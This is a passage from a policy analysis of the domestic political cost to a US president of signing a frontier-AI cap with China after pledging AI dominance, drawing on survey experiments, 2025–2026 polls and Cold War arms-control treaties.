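The finding does not show how Americans would react to a hawk who had also promised a specific victory and then signed a compromise. If his reputation were worth 10 points and the broken promise cost him 7, he would still come out 3 points ahead of a dove who had promised nothing. (These numbers are invented, and a small change in either would reverse the result.)

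A leader also needs the other government to reciprocate, and a hawk may be at a disadvantage there. In April and May 2021, more than 4,500 Americans read a story set in 2027 in which a Russian president closed military bases in the Arctic, then said whether the United States should close some of its own. In one version, the United States had nine bases to Russia's seven, and the Russian president closed one. About 30 per cent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if he was known as a hawk, and the share was 16 percentage points higher if he was known as a dove. Respondents were also far more likely to believe that a dove sincerely wanted peace.

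Chinese officials might similarly suspect a trick if an American president who had demanded "unchallenged" dominance proposed a cap on frontier AI. The study tested only Americans, so it is unclear how closely Chinese opinion follows the same pattern. If it does, the reputation that helps a president win domestic support for an agreement would also make it harder to negotiate one with China.

In a version of the Arctic story with the numbers reversed, Russia had nine bases and the United States seven. When Russia closed one base and stayed ahead, only 18 per cent of American respondents wanted to close any US bases, and the Russian leader's reputation made no significant difference. When Russia closed seven, leaving the United States ahead, support for closing US bases in return rose to 44 per cent. A cut that preserved an American lead in AI should therefore be easier to defend than an equal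 ceiling, whoever signs it.

### From the experiments to a cap

A president who signs a cap on frontier AI most resembles the president in these experiments who drops a threat, since both start with a tough public line and then settle for less. That comparison suggests a penalty of 22 points, the figure Levy and colleagues found. But the dominance pledge is vaguer than a threat to send troops, and the penalty for going back on vaguer commitments is smaller. It was about 15 points in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, and 12 for the unconditional promise in Levy and colleagues'. A reasonable range for the penalty among people who see a cap as a broken promise is therefore 12 to 22 points.

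In the experiments every respondent read the promise and the breach within a few minutes, whereas many voters may never connect the two. Suppose 30 per cent of the public saw a broken promise (the 30 per cent is invented). The overall loss would then be

0.30 × 22 = 6.6 points

With the lower penalty of 12 points, the estimate would be 3.6 points. If a serious accident convinced half of those people that the president was right to change course, and they stopped holding it against him, the higher estimate would fall from 6.6 points to 3.3.

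The calculation assumes that people who notice the breach would react like the average respondent, but they probably would not. They would tend to follow politics closely, and Tomz found larger audience costs among politically active citizens. But they would also tend to have firm opinions about AI or China, and Chaudoin found weaker effects among people with firm opinions. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

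A loss of 6.6 points would also be less serious than it sounds, because the experiments measured approval of how the president handled one situation. A voter can disapprove of a cap but still approve of the president overall and vote for his party because of prices or immigration. Trager and Vavreck defend the measure by noting that general approval ratings are closely related to the chances of re-election, but they asked about a single crisis with nothing else happening.

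Respondents read one story once and answered immediately, so the real figure could be higher or lower than 30 per cent. Opponents of a cap could replay Trump's speeches for months, which might raise it. The White House would spend the same months explaining why the agreement was a victory, and many voters would lose interest, which might lower it.

The missing experiment on an AI pledge would be fairly easy to design. Half the respondents would read that a president had promised American dominance in AI, and half would read nothing about a promise. All would then read that he had signed an agreement with China setting an equal ceiling for both countries. The difference in approval between the groups would be the net effect of the pledge, including any credibility it gave him as a hawk. To study the effect of an accident as well, the researchers would have to include it in half of the stories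 with a promise and half of those without one. Levy and colleagues did not vary their new information this way. The groups would also need to be large. With about 370 people in each, Levy and colleagues' estimates could be off by about 7 points either way, more than the whole loss in the example above.

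## What Americans say about racing China and limiting AI

Until someone runs an experiment on the AI pledge, polls can at least estimate how many Americans want their country to lead in AI, how many would accept slower development for safety, and whether Republicans differ from everyone else. Polls can't measure the audience cost, because they don't compare reactions to a president who promised dominance with reactions to one who did not.

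### How many people want America to be first

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent of adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. Pew surveyed 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June 2026, before that summer's AI security incidents.

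*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a Gallup poll a year earlier, 79 per cent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew's total is similar, at 77 per cent, if its "somewhat important" answers are included. So about three-quarters of Americans would like their country to be ahead, and roughly two-fifths care a lot.

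A similar share cared a lot in spring 2025, before the Action Plan came out. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated American leadership 10 out of 10, meaning "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND concluded that the public gives "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win. That reading is generous because the question was about leadership rather than "unchallenged" dominance, and respondents could choose 10 without giving anything up.

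Competition with China looks less pressing when people rate it alongside other goals. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. Keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were each rated extremely or very important for the government by about eight in ten adults. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

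Many Americans also doubt that their country has a lead in AI to give up. Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Another 18 per cent said the two were about equal, and a third were unsure. Even among Republicans, 30 per cent put China ahead and 17 per cent the United States.

This could change how voters see the terms of a cap. An equal ceiling conflicts sharply with the wording of the 2025 texts, but a voter who believes China is winning might welcome it as a way to stop China pulling further ahead. That voter might instead want America to speed up and see any limit as accepting defeat. The poll doesn't show which reaction is more common.

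The people who care most about American leadership in AI may also be the most likely to notice a broken promise. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. So did 50 per cent of graduates and 39 per cent of people without a degree. RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications valued American leadership more, after allowing for age, sex and education. If familiarity causes that attitude, the number of people who care about the pledge may be growing, since Gallup (2026) found that 68 per cent of adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent in 2025. But enthusiasm for American AI could instead lead people to learn more about it.

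### When safety has a price

Gallup also asked people to choose between safety and speed. Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

Since 80 per cent chose the rules and 79 per cent wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, at least 59 per cent must have wanted both. A president signing a cap would need to worry more about this group than about the 9 per cent. People who wanted both would accept a slower pace, but might object if the agreement let China overtake the United States.

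CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, after the summer's incidents, found that people still generally wanted to slow AI development and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also still thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict if America slows down alone, but not if both countries slow down and America keeps its lead.

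Unlike Gallup, Napolitan News Service (2026) mentioned a possible Chinese lead in its question. In March 2026, it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three per cent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 per cent said strict regulation was, and 23 per cent were unsure.

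Three weeks later, Change Research found a clear majority for stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that among the 2,702 registered voters surveyed, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The difference from Napolitan's result may be largely because Change Research made people choose, whereas Napolitan let them say they were not sure. Among those in Napolitan's survey who did choose, 57 per cent were more worried about limited regulation.

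Before 2025, a plurality in a poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, leaned the other way, seeing Chinese leadership in AI as a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The two results do not prove that opinion has shifted, because America's New Majority Project presented Chinese leadership as the danger, while Napolitan said only that regulation "might" allow it. The wish for restraint is not new. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulation in a 2023 survey that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced systems.

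Napolitan's repeated question is a better guide to change. On 23 and 24 July 2025, starting the day the Action Plan came out, 48 per cent of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28 per cent thought they were bad. By March 2026 the figures were 39 per cent each. Opinion of AI had therefore worsened before the summer's incidents, while the administration was promising to win the race.

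None of this is quite support for a cap. A safety standard lets a developer build a larger system once it has met the requirements, whereas a cap forbids the larger system. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. They also preferred a temporary ban to no rules, by 63 per cent to 17. A cap would probably be less popular than testing requirements, but voters might accept it if they thought the alternative was to do nothing.

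The summer's incidents do not seem to have weakened support for standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews from 24 to 27 September, found that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Seventy-three per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

People who fear AI do not always want to restrain it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The researchers expected respondents who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found that these respondents were more supportive. Hawkish respondents were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some people may see dangerous technology as something their own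 side needs. Some of the Americans who worry about human survival may likewise want their country to reach the most powerful systems first.

Napolitan and Change Research asked about rules that could let China lead, which are harder to accept than a mutual cap. Lundgren and Tallberg came closer to testing the design of an agreement. Their paper *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,012 respondents in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could see which features won support. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, put government or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

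Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Making the rules international rather than national had no clear effect on Americans' support. The proposals did not specify whether China would take part.

Vigers and Lall report that 42 per cent of Gallup's respondents wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. Because the question was about working with allies, the answers are little help in predicting how Americans would react to an agreement with a rival.

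### Republicans and everyone else

The gap between the parties ranges from 7 to 24 points, depending on the question. The table adds two more surveys. One is by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other, *Trump and AI* (2026), polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

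| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
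| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |

Republicans and Democrats largely agree that safety should come first. They disagree more about whether AI is moving too fast now and whether the government has done enough. One likely reason is that people's answers to these last two questions depend more on what they think of the Trump administration.

More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so a cap would have support in Trump's own party. But 54 per cent also highly value leadership. The firmest opponents of a cap are probably among the 18 per cent of Republicans in *Trump and AI* who put innovation ahead of safety. They might object to the agreement whatever Trump had promised, and their opposition would then be a policy loss (P) rather than an audience cost.

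*Trump and AI* also asked whether people thought Trump himself put innovation or safety first. Overall, 55 per cent said innovation, 13 per cent said safety and 32 per cent were unsure. Among Republicans, 42 per cent said innovation and 28 per cent said safety. Republicans who think he already puts safety first would have little reason to see a cap as a reversal.

Democrats were the most likely to say that Trump put innovation first, at 63 per cent. But only 4 per cent of them approved of his performance as president, so he had almost no Democratic support to lose. The audience cost for Trump would have to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were less likely to say that he put innovation first. A Republican successor who started with more Democratic support would have more of it to lose.

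In the same survey, 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent were unsure. If he presented a cap on frontier AI as a victory, some of the undecided would probably believe him.

Republican voters have become less supportive of Trump, though. Strength In Numbers' *Trump's approval hits a new low of 33% as Republicans sour* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents approved of him in September. Among people who voted for him in 2024, strong approval had fallen from 53 per cent in May 2025 to 35 per cent.

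Partisan loyalty could hurt a Democrat who signed the same agreement. Republicans who tell pollsters that safety comes first might still oppose a limit signed by a Democratic president, so the 73 per cent in the table is a poor predictor of their support for one.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. According to Labow, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small lead. Matt Levendusky, who also ran one of the experiments on empty threats, said in a statement carried by the Miami Herald (2026) that bipartisan concern offers "real potential rewards to either party" if it can persuade the public that its approach is right.

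### Liking a cap and forgiving the signer

Even a popular cap on training runs could carry an audience cost. A voter might welcome the cap and still decide that a president who had promised to win the AI race, then agreed to limit it, could not be trusted on other matters. A poll that measures only support for slowing AI cannot detect that reaction.

AI may also matter too little to most voters for either the popularity or the penalty to affect an election. But 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026), and Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

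Both questions mentioned AI, so respondents did not bring it up themselves. When Strength In Numbers asked for the single most important problem facing the country, 38 per cent named prices. In Boston 25 News' *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, about eight in ten voters put the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds named health care and the war in Iran. A voter can sincerely consider AI regulation urgent and still choose a candidate based on the price of petrol. This makes w smaller in the audience-cost formula, because a point of approval on AI is worth less to a president than a point on prices.

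People who have no opinion are harder to classify. AP-NORC found that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved. *Trump and AI* found 19 per cent approving, 52 per cent disapproving and 29 per cent unsure. The samples differed too, but some AP-NORC respondents probably held their opinions weakly. Chaudoin's trade experiment suggests that people without firm views may react most to a broken commitment, while the sanctions experiment suggests that people who wanted the promised policy judge most harshly. On AI, those two groups would be the undecided and the enthusiasts for American supremacy, who could be quite different people.

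None of these polls measures how many people know that Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy, which is the most important number for estimating the audience cost. The question about his priorities comes closest, but someone can guess that he favours innovation without having heard of the order or the Action Plan.

The 43 per cent who place a high value on leadership offer a starting point. Suppose half of them knew of the pledge and saw a cap as breaking it, and nobody else minded. (The half is invented.) About 21.5 per cent of the public would then hold the reversal against the president. With the penalties of 12 to 22 points from the experiments, his overall loss would be

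0.215 × 12 = 2.6 points, or 0.215 × 22 = 4.7 points

If only a fifth of them made the connection, the loss would be 1.0 to 1.9 points. Among Republicans, 54 per cent of whom value leadership highly, the loss under the first assumption would be 3.2 to 5.9 points, which would matter more in a primary than in a general election.

A pollster could replace the invented share with a measured one by asking people whether they had heard the president promise American dominance in AI, and whether signing a cap that also bound China would break that promise.

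## Presidents who promised superiority and then signed limits

In polls and experiments, people imagine a president signing a limit, but several Cold War presidents actually signed one, some after promising military superiority over the Soviet Union. The table compares six presidents, with vote counts from Kreps and colleagues. Carter and Obama had spoken of abolishing nuclear weapons rather than dominating with them, so their treaties suggest how much domestic opposition a dove faces over a similar limit.

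| President | Earlier public position | Limit signed | Senate vote | Price at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Nuclear forces "second to none" (1960) | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | Written assurances about nuclear weapons policy |
| Nixon | Superiority (1968), then "sufficiency" (1969) | ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 88–2 on each | Weapons he already wanted; the Jackson amendment |
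| Carter | Eventual elimination of nuclear weapons (1977) | SALT II, 1979 | None | Extra defence spending, offered in vain |
| Reagan | Party platform promising military superiority (1980) | INF Treaty, 1987 | 93–5 | A revolt by conservative activists; a dispute over missile defence |
| George W. Bush | Military strength "beyond challenge" (2002) | Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 95–0 | Almost nothing |
| Obama | A world without nuclear weapons (2009) | New START, 2010 | 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

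### Kennedy and the missile gap

John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in missiles. In one campaign speech he said the next president must ask Congress for the money to build "a nuclear capacity second to none".

The Soviet lead was a myth. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Kennedy "consistently mischaracterized the strategic trend lines". Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy, once in office, feared foreign governments would believe America was as weak as he had said, so he sent his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, to give a speech setting out its real strength. By 1963 even critics of his policy took American superiority for granted, so Kennedy could say that he had kept his promise before he agreed to any limit.

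The test ban also left most of the arms race unrestricted. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both countries could go on testing underground and building as many weapons as they liked. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow disliked. The negotiators then finished the treaty in 12 days.

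Thomas Power, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and missiles, told senators that the treaty was against the national interest. Time reported his doubt that the country "can or would maintain its present undisputed superiority" if it ratified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, acknowledged some military disadvantages but disagreed with him. He objected to the treaty's effect on American power, and would have done so even if Kennedy had never mentioned missiles in 1960.

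Kennedy still had to reassure the Senate. Its party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that he clarify his policy, and on 10 September 1963 Kennedy (1963) sent them a letter meant to "dispel any fears or concerns" among senators. Among other things, he promised to continue testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later. A president who agreed to cap the largest training runs could similarly promise that military research and work on smaller models would continue as before.

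### Nixon, Carter and the demand for equality

In the 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon promised to restore American superiority, but at his first press conference as president, in January 1969, he said "sufficiency" was a better term than either superiority or parity. By the time he signed arms limits in Moscow in May 1972, Americans had been hearing the softer word for more than three years. To do the same with AI, a president would have to stop talking about dominance well before the negotiations ended.

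Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement restricted the building of new long-range missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more missiles, but the United States kept better ones, including some that could carry several warheads to separate targets (MIRVs).

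Kreps and colleagues show that Nixon worked hard for his 88–2 votes without giving up much. When the Joint Chiefs demanded new weapons, he agreed to the Trident submarine and B-1 bomber programs, which his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Just before the summit, Nixon told his staff that their priority was "to talk to the hawks". Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, expected trouble from the Republican right but thought "they have nowhere else to go".

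Nixon's lasting concession went to a Democrat, Henry Jackson, the leading hawk in the Senate. Jackson disliked the Soviet advantage in numbers, and the White House supported his amendment calling for equality in any later treaty. In effect, Jackson let Nixon have an unequal agreement in exchange for a promise of equality in the next one.

Hawks demanded equality in 1972 because the United States was behind in numbers. American developers are ahead in AI, so a senator in Jackson's position would more likely insist that a treaty preserve the lead. Congress could write that demand into its approval of a first, modest agreement, and American negotiators would then have to seek the terms China is least likely to accept. Voters who think China is already ahead might prefer Jackson's original demand for equality.

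Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, faced much of the anger on the right. Goldfien recounts how Ronald Reagan ran against Ford in the 1976 Republican primaries and attacked détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow that included the SALT agreements. Ford won the nomination but lost the election. If Trump signed a cap, the next Republican candidate might similarly have to defend it against a rival who thought it weak.

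Ford left Jimmy Carter a nearly finished SALT II agreement, but Carter set it aside because he wanted deeper cuts. He had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he then cancelled the B-1 bomber, a decision his secretary of state later called "politically costly". When he signed a different version of SALT II in June 1979, many senators already thought he was soft on defence.

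Under the new treaty, the two countries would have equal ceilings on their long-range missiles and bombers, as the Jackson amendment had demanded. Jackson still compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. A hawk who distrusts the president may vote against a treaty even if it meets his stated conditions.

Carter needed another senator whom undecided colleagues would follow. One undecided senator, Lawton Chiles of Florida, told a reporter that SALT "hurts your head" and that most senators looked for somebody they could trust. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, was planning to run for president and came out against the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for knowing about defence. Nunn said he would support SALT II in return for a much larger military budget.

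Carter had asked for defence spending to grow 3 per cent above inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted publicly in July, gave some ground in October, and on 12 December announced an increase of around 4 per cent. Unlike Nixon, he did not want the extra spending he agreed to. Three senators on the other side of the debate warned him not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building weapons it did not cover.

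In August a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the hearings, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in mid-to-late August.

Carter bargained with senators over SALT II for six months, and the Senate later took almost as long to approve Reagan's INF Treaty. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before the Senate voted on Carter's treaty. An AI agreement would face a similar risk. If Chinese hackers broke into an American laboratory while senators were still negotiating over side payments, a president could lose votes already won.

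### Reagan and the INF Treaty

Reagan's 1980 presidential campaign produced the closest Cold War parallel to the language of 2025. The Republican Party said in its platform that year that the Soviet Union was achieving military superiority, and promised to close the gap and "ultimately reach the position of military superiority that the American people demand". It also endorsed a congressional resolution calling for "overall military and technological superiority over the Soviet Union". Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, wrote in *Republican Party Platform* that "superiority" was the word that separated supporters of military strength from supporters of détente.

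Seven years later Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. It abolished a class of ground-launched missiles on both sides, including American ones in Europe. Reagan thereby gave up medium-range missiles that his party's 1980 platform, taken literally, had promised to deploy there.

Reagan had deployed his missiles first, though, which gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. The ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history built around the recollections of chief American negotiator Maynard Glitman, credits the treaty to the unity of the NATO allies and to Gorbachev's conclusion that he would rather have no such missiles anywhere than face the American Pershings. Reagan could therefore present the treaty as a result of the build-up. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), Senate Republicans wanted the treaty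 because 1988 was an election year and its success would illustrate "peace through strength". A president who signed an AI cap could likewise claim that Stargate and the race had made China willing to negotiate.

Reagan's promise left him more room to accept limits than Trump's does. NZPA-Reuter's *Republicans adopt hard-Right policy*, a news report from July 1980, pointed out that the Republican platform did not bind the candidate and that nominees often ignored such pledges. In his acceptance speech, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Reagan said that the country "must always stand ready to negotiate in good faith". The platform's standard for arms control was to refuse any agreement that endangered American security or "locks the United States into a position of military inferiority", and an agreement that left the two sides equal could meet it. Trump put his own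 name to the demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which would be hard to reconcile with an equal ceiling on AI.

The terms of the INF Treaty also favoured the United States. The treaty set an equal ceiling of zero, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles to reach it, as the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty Goes to Senate on 17-2 Committee Vote* noted. An equal ceiling on AI training would require more of the country with the larger systems, which at present is the United States. Reagan's success is therefore better evidence of how Americans would receive a cap that required more of China than one that required more of the United States.

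Even these terms drew fierce opposition from conservatives. Four days before the signing, Howard Phillips, who led the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". Richard Viguerie, a conservative fundraiser, said the president had "changed sides" on important matters and was now allied with "the liberals, the Democrats and the Soviets". The two men announced an Anti-Appeasement Alliance with about 25 founding members. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported that every Republican hoping to succeed Reagan, except Vice President George H. W. Bush, was denouncing the treaty or declining to support it.

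Reagan had helped to provoke them. In a television interview the day before, he said that the treaty's critics were ignorant of its verification provisions, and that some of them had accepted deep down that war was inevitable. At a White House meeting, Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader and a presidential candidate, challenged him about the first remark. Another Republican senator, Malcolm Wallop, called Reagan's comments "offensive", according to Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse*.

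Viguerie's charge that Reagan had changed sides is the best evidence of an inconsistency cost in any of these cases. But Viguerie had been criticising Reagan for years before the INF Treaty, and the people making this charge would have opposed the treaty under any president. Most of their anger should therefore be counted under policy losses (P) in the inequality, although Reagan's old promises gave them a more wounding way to express it.

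The activists had little strength in the Senate, where the treaty's opponents needed 34 votes to defeat it. Two days before the final vote, Jesse Helms, a hard-line Republican, proposed an amendment that would have let either country leave the treaty if the other spread false information. He lost 89 to 9, according to Voteview. On 27 May 1988 only four Republicans and one Democrat voted against the treaty itself (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*). Dole, who had been noncommittal in December, now called it "America's treaty" (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*).

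Reagan did face one demand from senators who wanted the treaty. According to an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a group that included Nunn used the debate to press its narrow reading of the 1972 ABM Treaty. That reading would have restricted tests for Reagan's missile defence programme. A hawkish president may therefore have to accept limits on another project he cares about to win approval. For example, Democrats might support Trump's cap on frontier AI only if he also accepted safety rules for smaller models.

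The presidential race gives a rough idea of how the treaty affected his party. The Republican candidates who kept their distance from it presumably expected primary voters to dislike it. Bush defended the treaty and won the nomination and then the presidency. He had many other advantages, including the vice presidency, so his victory does not prove that the treaty helped him. But it suggests that a candidate could survive being close to a president who had compromised, which would matter to Vance.

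According to Goldfien, public approval of Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union rose sharply when he began to negotiate seriously, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation. That fits the hawk's advantage, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Reagan was dealing with a different Soviet Union. In a poll taken around the time of the signing, 60 per cent of Americans agreed that Gorbachev was different from earlier Soviet leaders. He had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons by 2000, taken a practical line on inspections and removed Andrei Gromyko, the veteran hard-line foreign minister. Carter had to defend SALT II while Soviet troops were entering Afghanistan.

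Reagan's reputation may also have helped on the Soviet side. In July 1986 Nixon visited Gorbachev and advised him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Being a hawk may have helped Reagan sell the agreement, but it may also be true that no American could have obtained it from Gorbachev's predecessors. Because Carter never negotiated with Gorbachev, there is no way to test whether a less hawkish president could have done the same.

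### Two similar treaties under Bush and Obama

George W. Bush and Barack Obama each signed a treaty with Russia to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Kreps and colleagues compare the two treaties because their terms were very similar. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts Bush made the deeper cut.

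Bush talked about superiority while limiting weapons. In June 2002, a week after signing the treaty in Moscow, he told graduating army cadets that America intended to keep military strengths "beyond challenge". The Senate still approved the treaty without a vote against it. Democrats complained that it had no inspection system of its own, and John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The administration replied that inspections under an older treaty would be enough and that relations with Russia were good. The Senate rejected Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification, 50 to 45.

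Obama, who needed at least nine Republican votes, expected a similar reception and did not get one. Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he could not see what the country got out of the treaty "except for the president to say he made another arms control deal". Jeff Sessions argued that a man who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, thought Bush could have told the same senators to trust him.

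Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he sent the New START treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans gained many seats in that November's elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Officials had at least 30 exchanges with the Republican senator Jon Kyl, but he refused to support the treaty. They kept the funding offer in place and won the support of another Republican senator, Bob Corker, and of former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty in December, with 32 per cent of Republican senators supporting it.

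Not all of the $85 billion can be attributed to Obama's being a dove, because he agreed that the weapons needed modernising and would have spent some of it without a treaty. By then, Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, the parties had moved further apart, and New START contained a new inspection system for senators to scrutinise. The comparison supports only the narrower point that senators approved a hawk's treaty with weak verification more readily than a dove's treaty with stronger verification, which took months of bargaining.

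The public paid little attention to New START. Pew Research Center's *Public's Views on Lame-Duck Issues* (2010), based on interviews with 1,500 adults in early December, found that 16 per cent had heard a lot about the treaty, 52 per cent had heard a little and 31 per cent had heard nothing at all. Of those who had heard at least something, 54 per cent wanted the Senate to approve it and 24 per cent did not. Republicans were evenly divided.

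Polls that included uninformed respondents found more support. The Arms Control Association's *New START Commands Broad Public Support* cites one from November in which 73 per cent were in favour. Obama still had to make concessions, because the senators whose votes he needed knew the subject. If a cap on AI attracted as little public attention, Trump or a successor could lose almost no support among voters for breaking a promise and still have trouble finding 67 votes in the Senate. An AI agreement might be harder to ignore, however, since most Americans say they know something about AI and, unlike missiles, it is available on their phones.

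### How far the cases apply to AI

None of these presidents seems to have lost a treaty because he had promised superiority. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. Republicans signed nine of them, and none of the nine drew more than six opposing votes in the Senate. Of the six that Democrats signed, Carter withdrew SALT II and the Senate rejected a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1999. If hawkish talk made later agreements much harder to secure, one would expect the Republican agreements to have had more trouble.

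But these presidents chose when to sign. Reagan waited seven years after his party's pledge, by which time he had built up the armed forces and found a willing partner. The Senate approved two smaller nuclear testing agreements, signed by Nixon in 1974 and Ford in 1976, by 98 votes to nil, but only in 1990. A list of signed agreements also leaves out those that presidents avoided because they expected a revolt. If the danger from frontier AI grows quickly, Trump or a successor may have to sign before it is politically convenient.

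The agreements also left presidents other ways to pursue superiority. Kennedy could still test underground, and Reagan kept his long-range missiles. A ban on MIRVs, the technology in which America was ahead, would have been the nearest equivalent to a cap on frontier AI, but Nixon did not seek one, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not have supported it. The ABM Treaty did restrain a new technology, and advocates of superiority continued to oppose it. The 1980 platform called for vigorous work on missile defence, Reagan's officials argued over how much the treaty allowed, and Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002. A cap on AI might pass the Senate easily and then face a similarly long campaign against it.

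Governments bought the missiles that these treaties limited, so no company lost a product it sold to the public when Reagan agreed to destroy the Pershings. A cap on AI would give private firms, their investors and their home-state senators reasons to object, and extra money for the Pentagon would not satisfy a cloud company. But a company that wanted limits on its competitors could lobby for the cap, whereas no missile-maker had an obvious motive to lobby for SALT.

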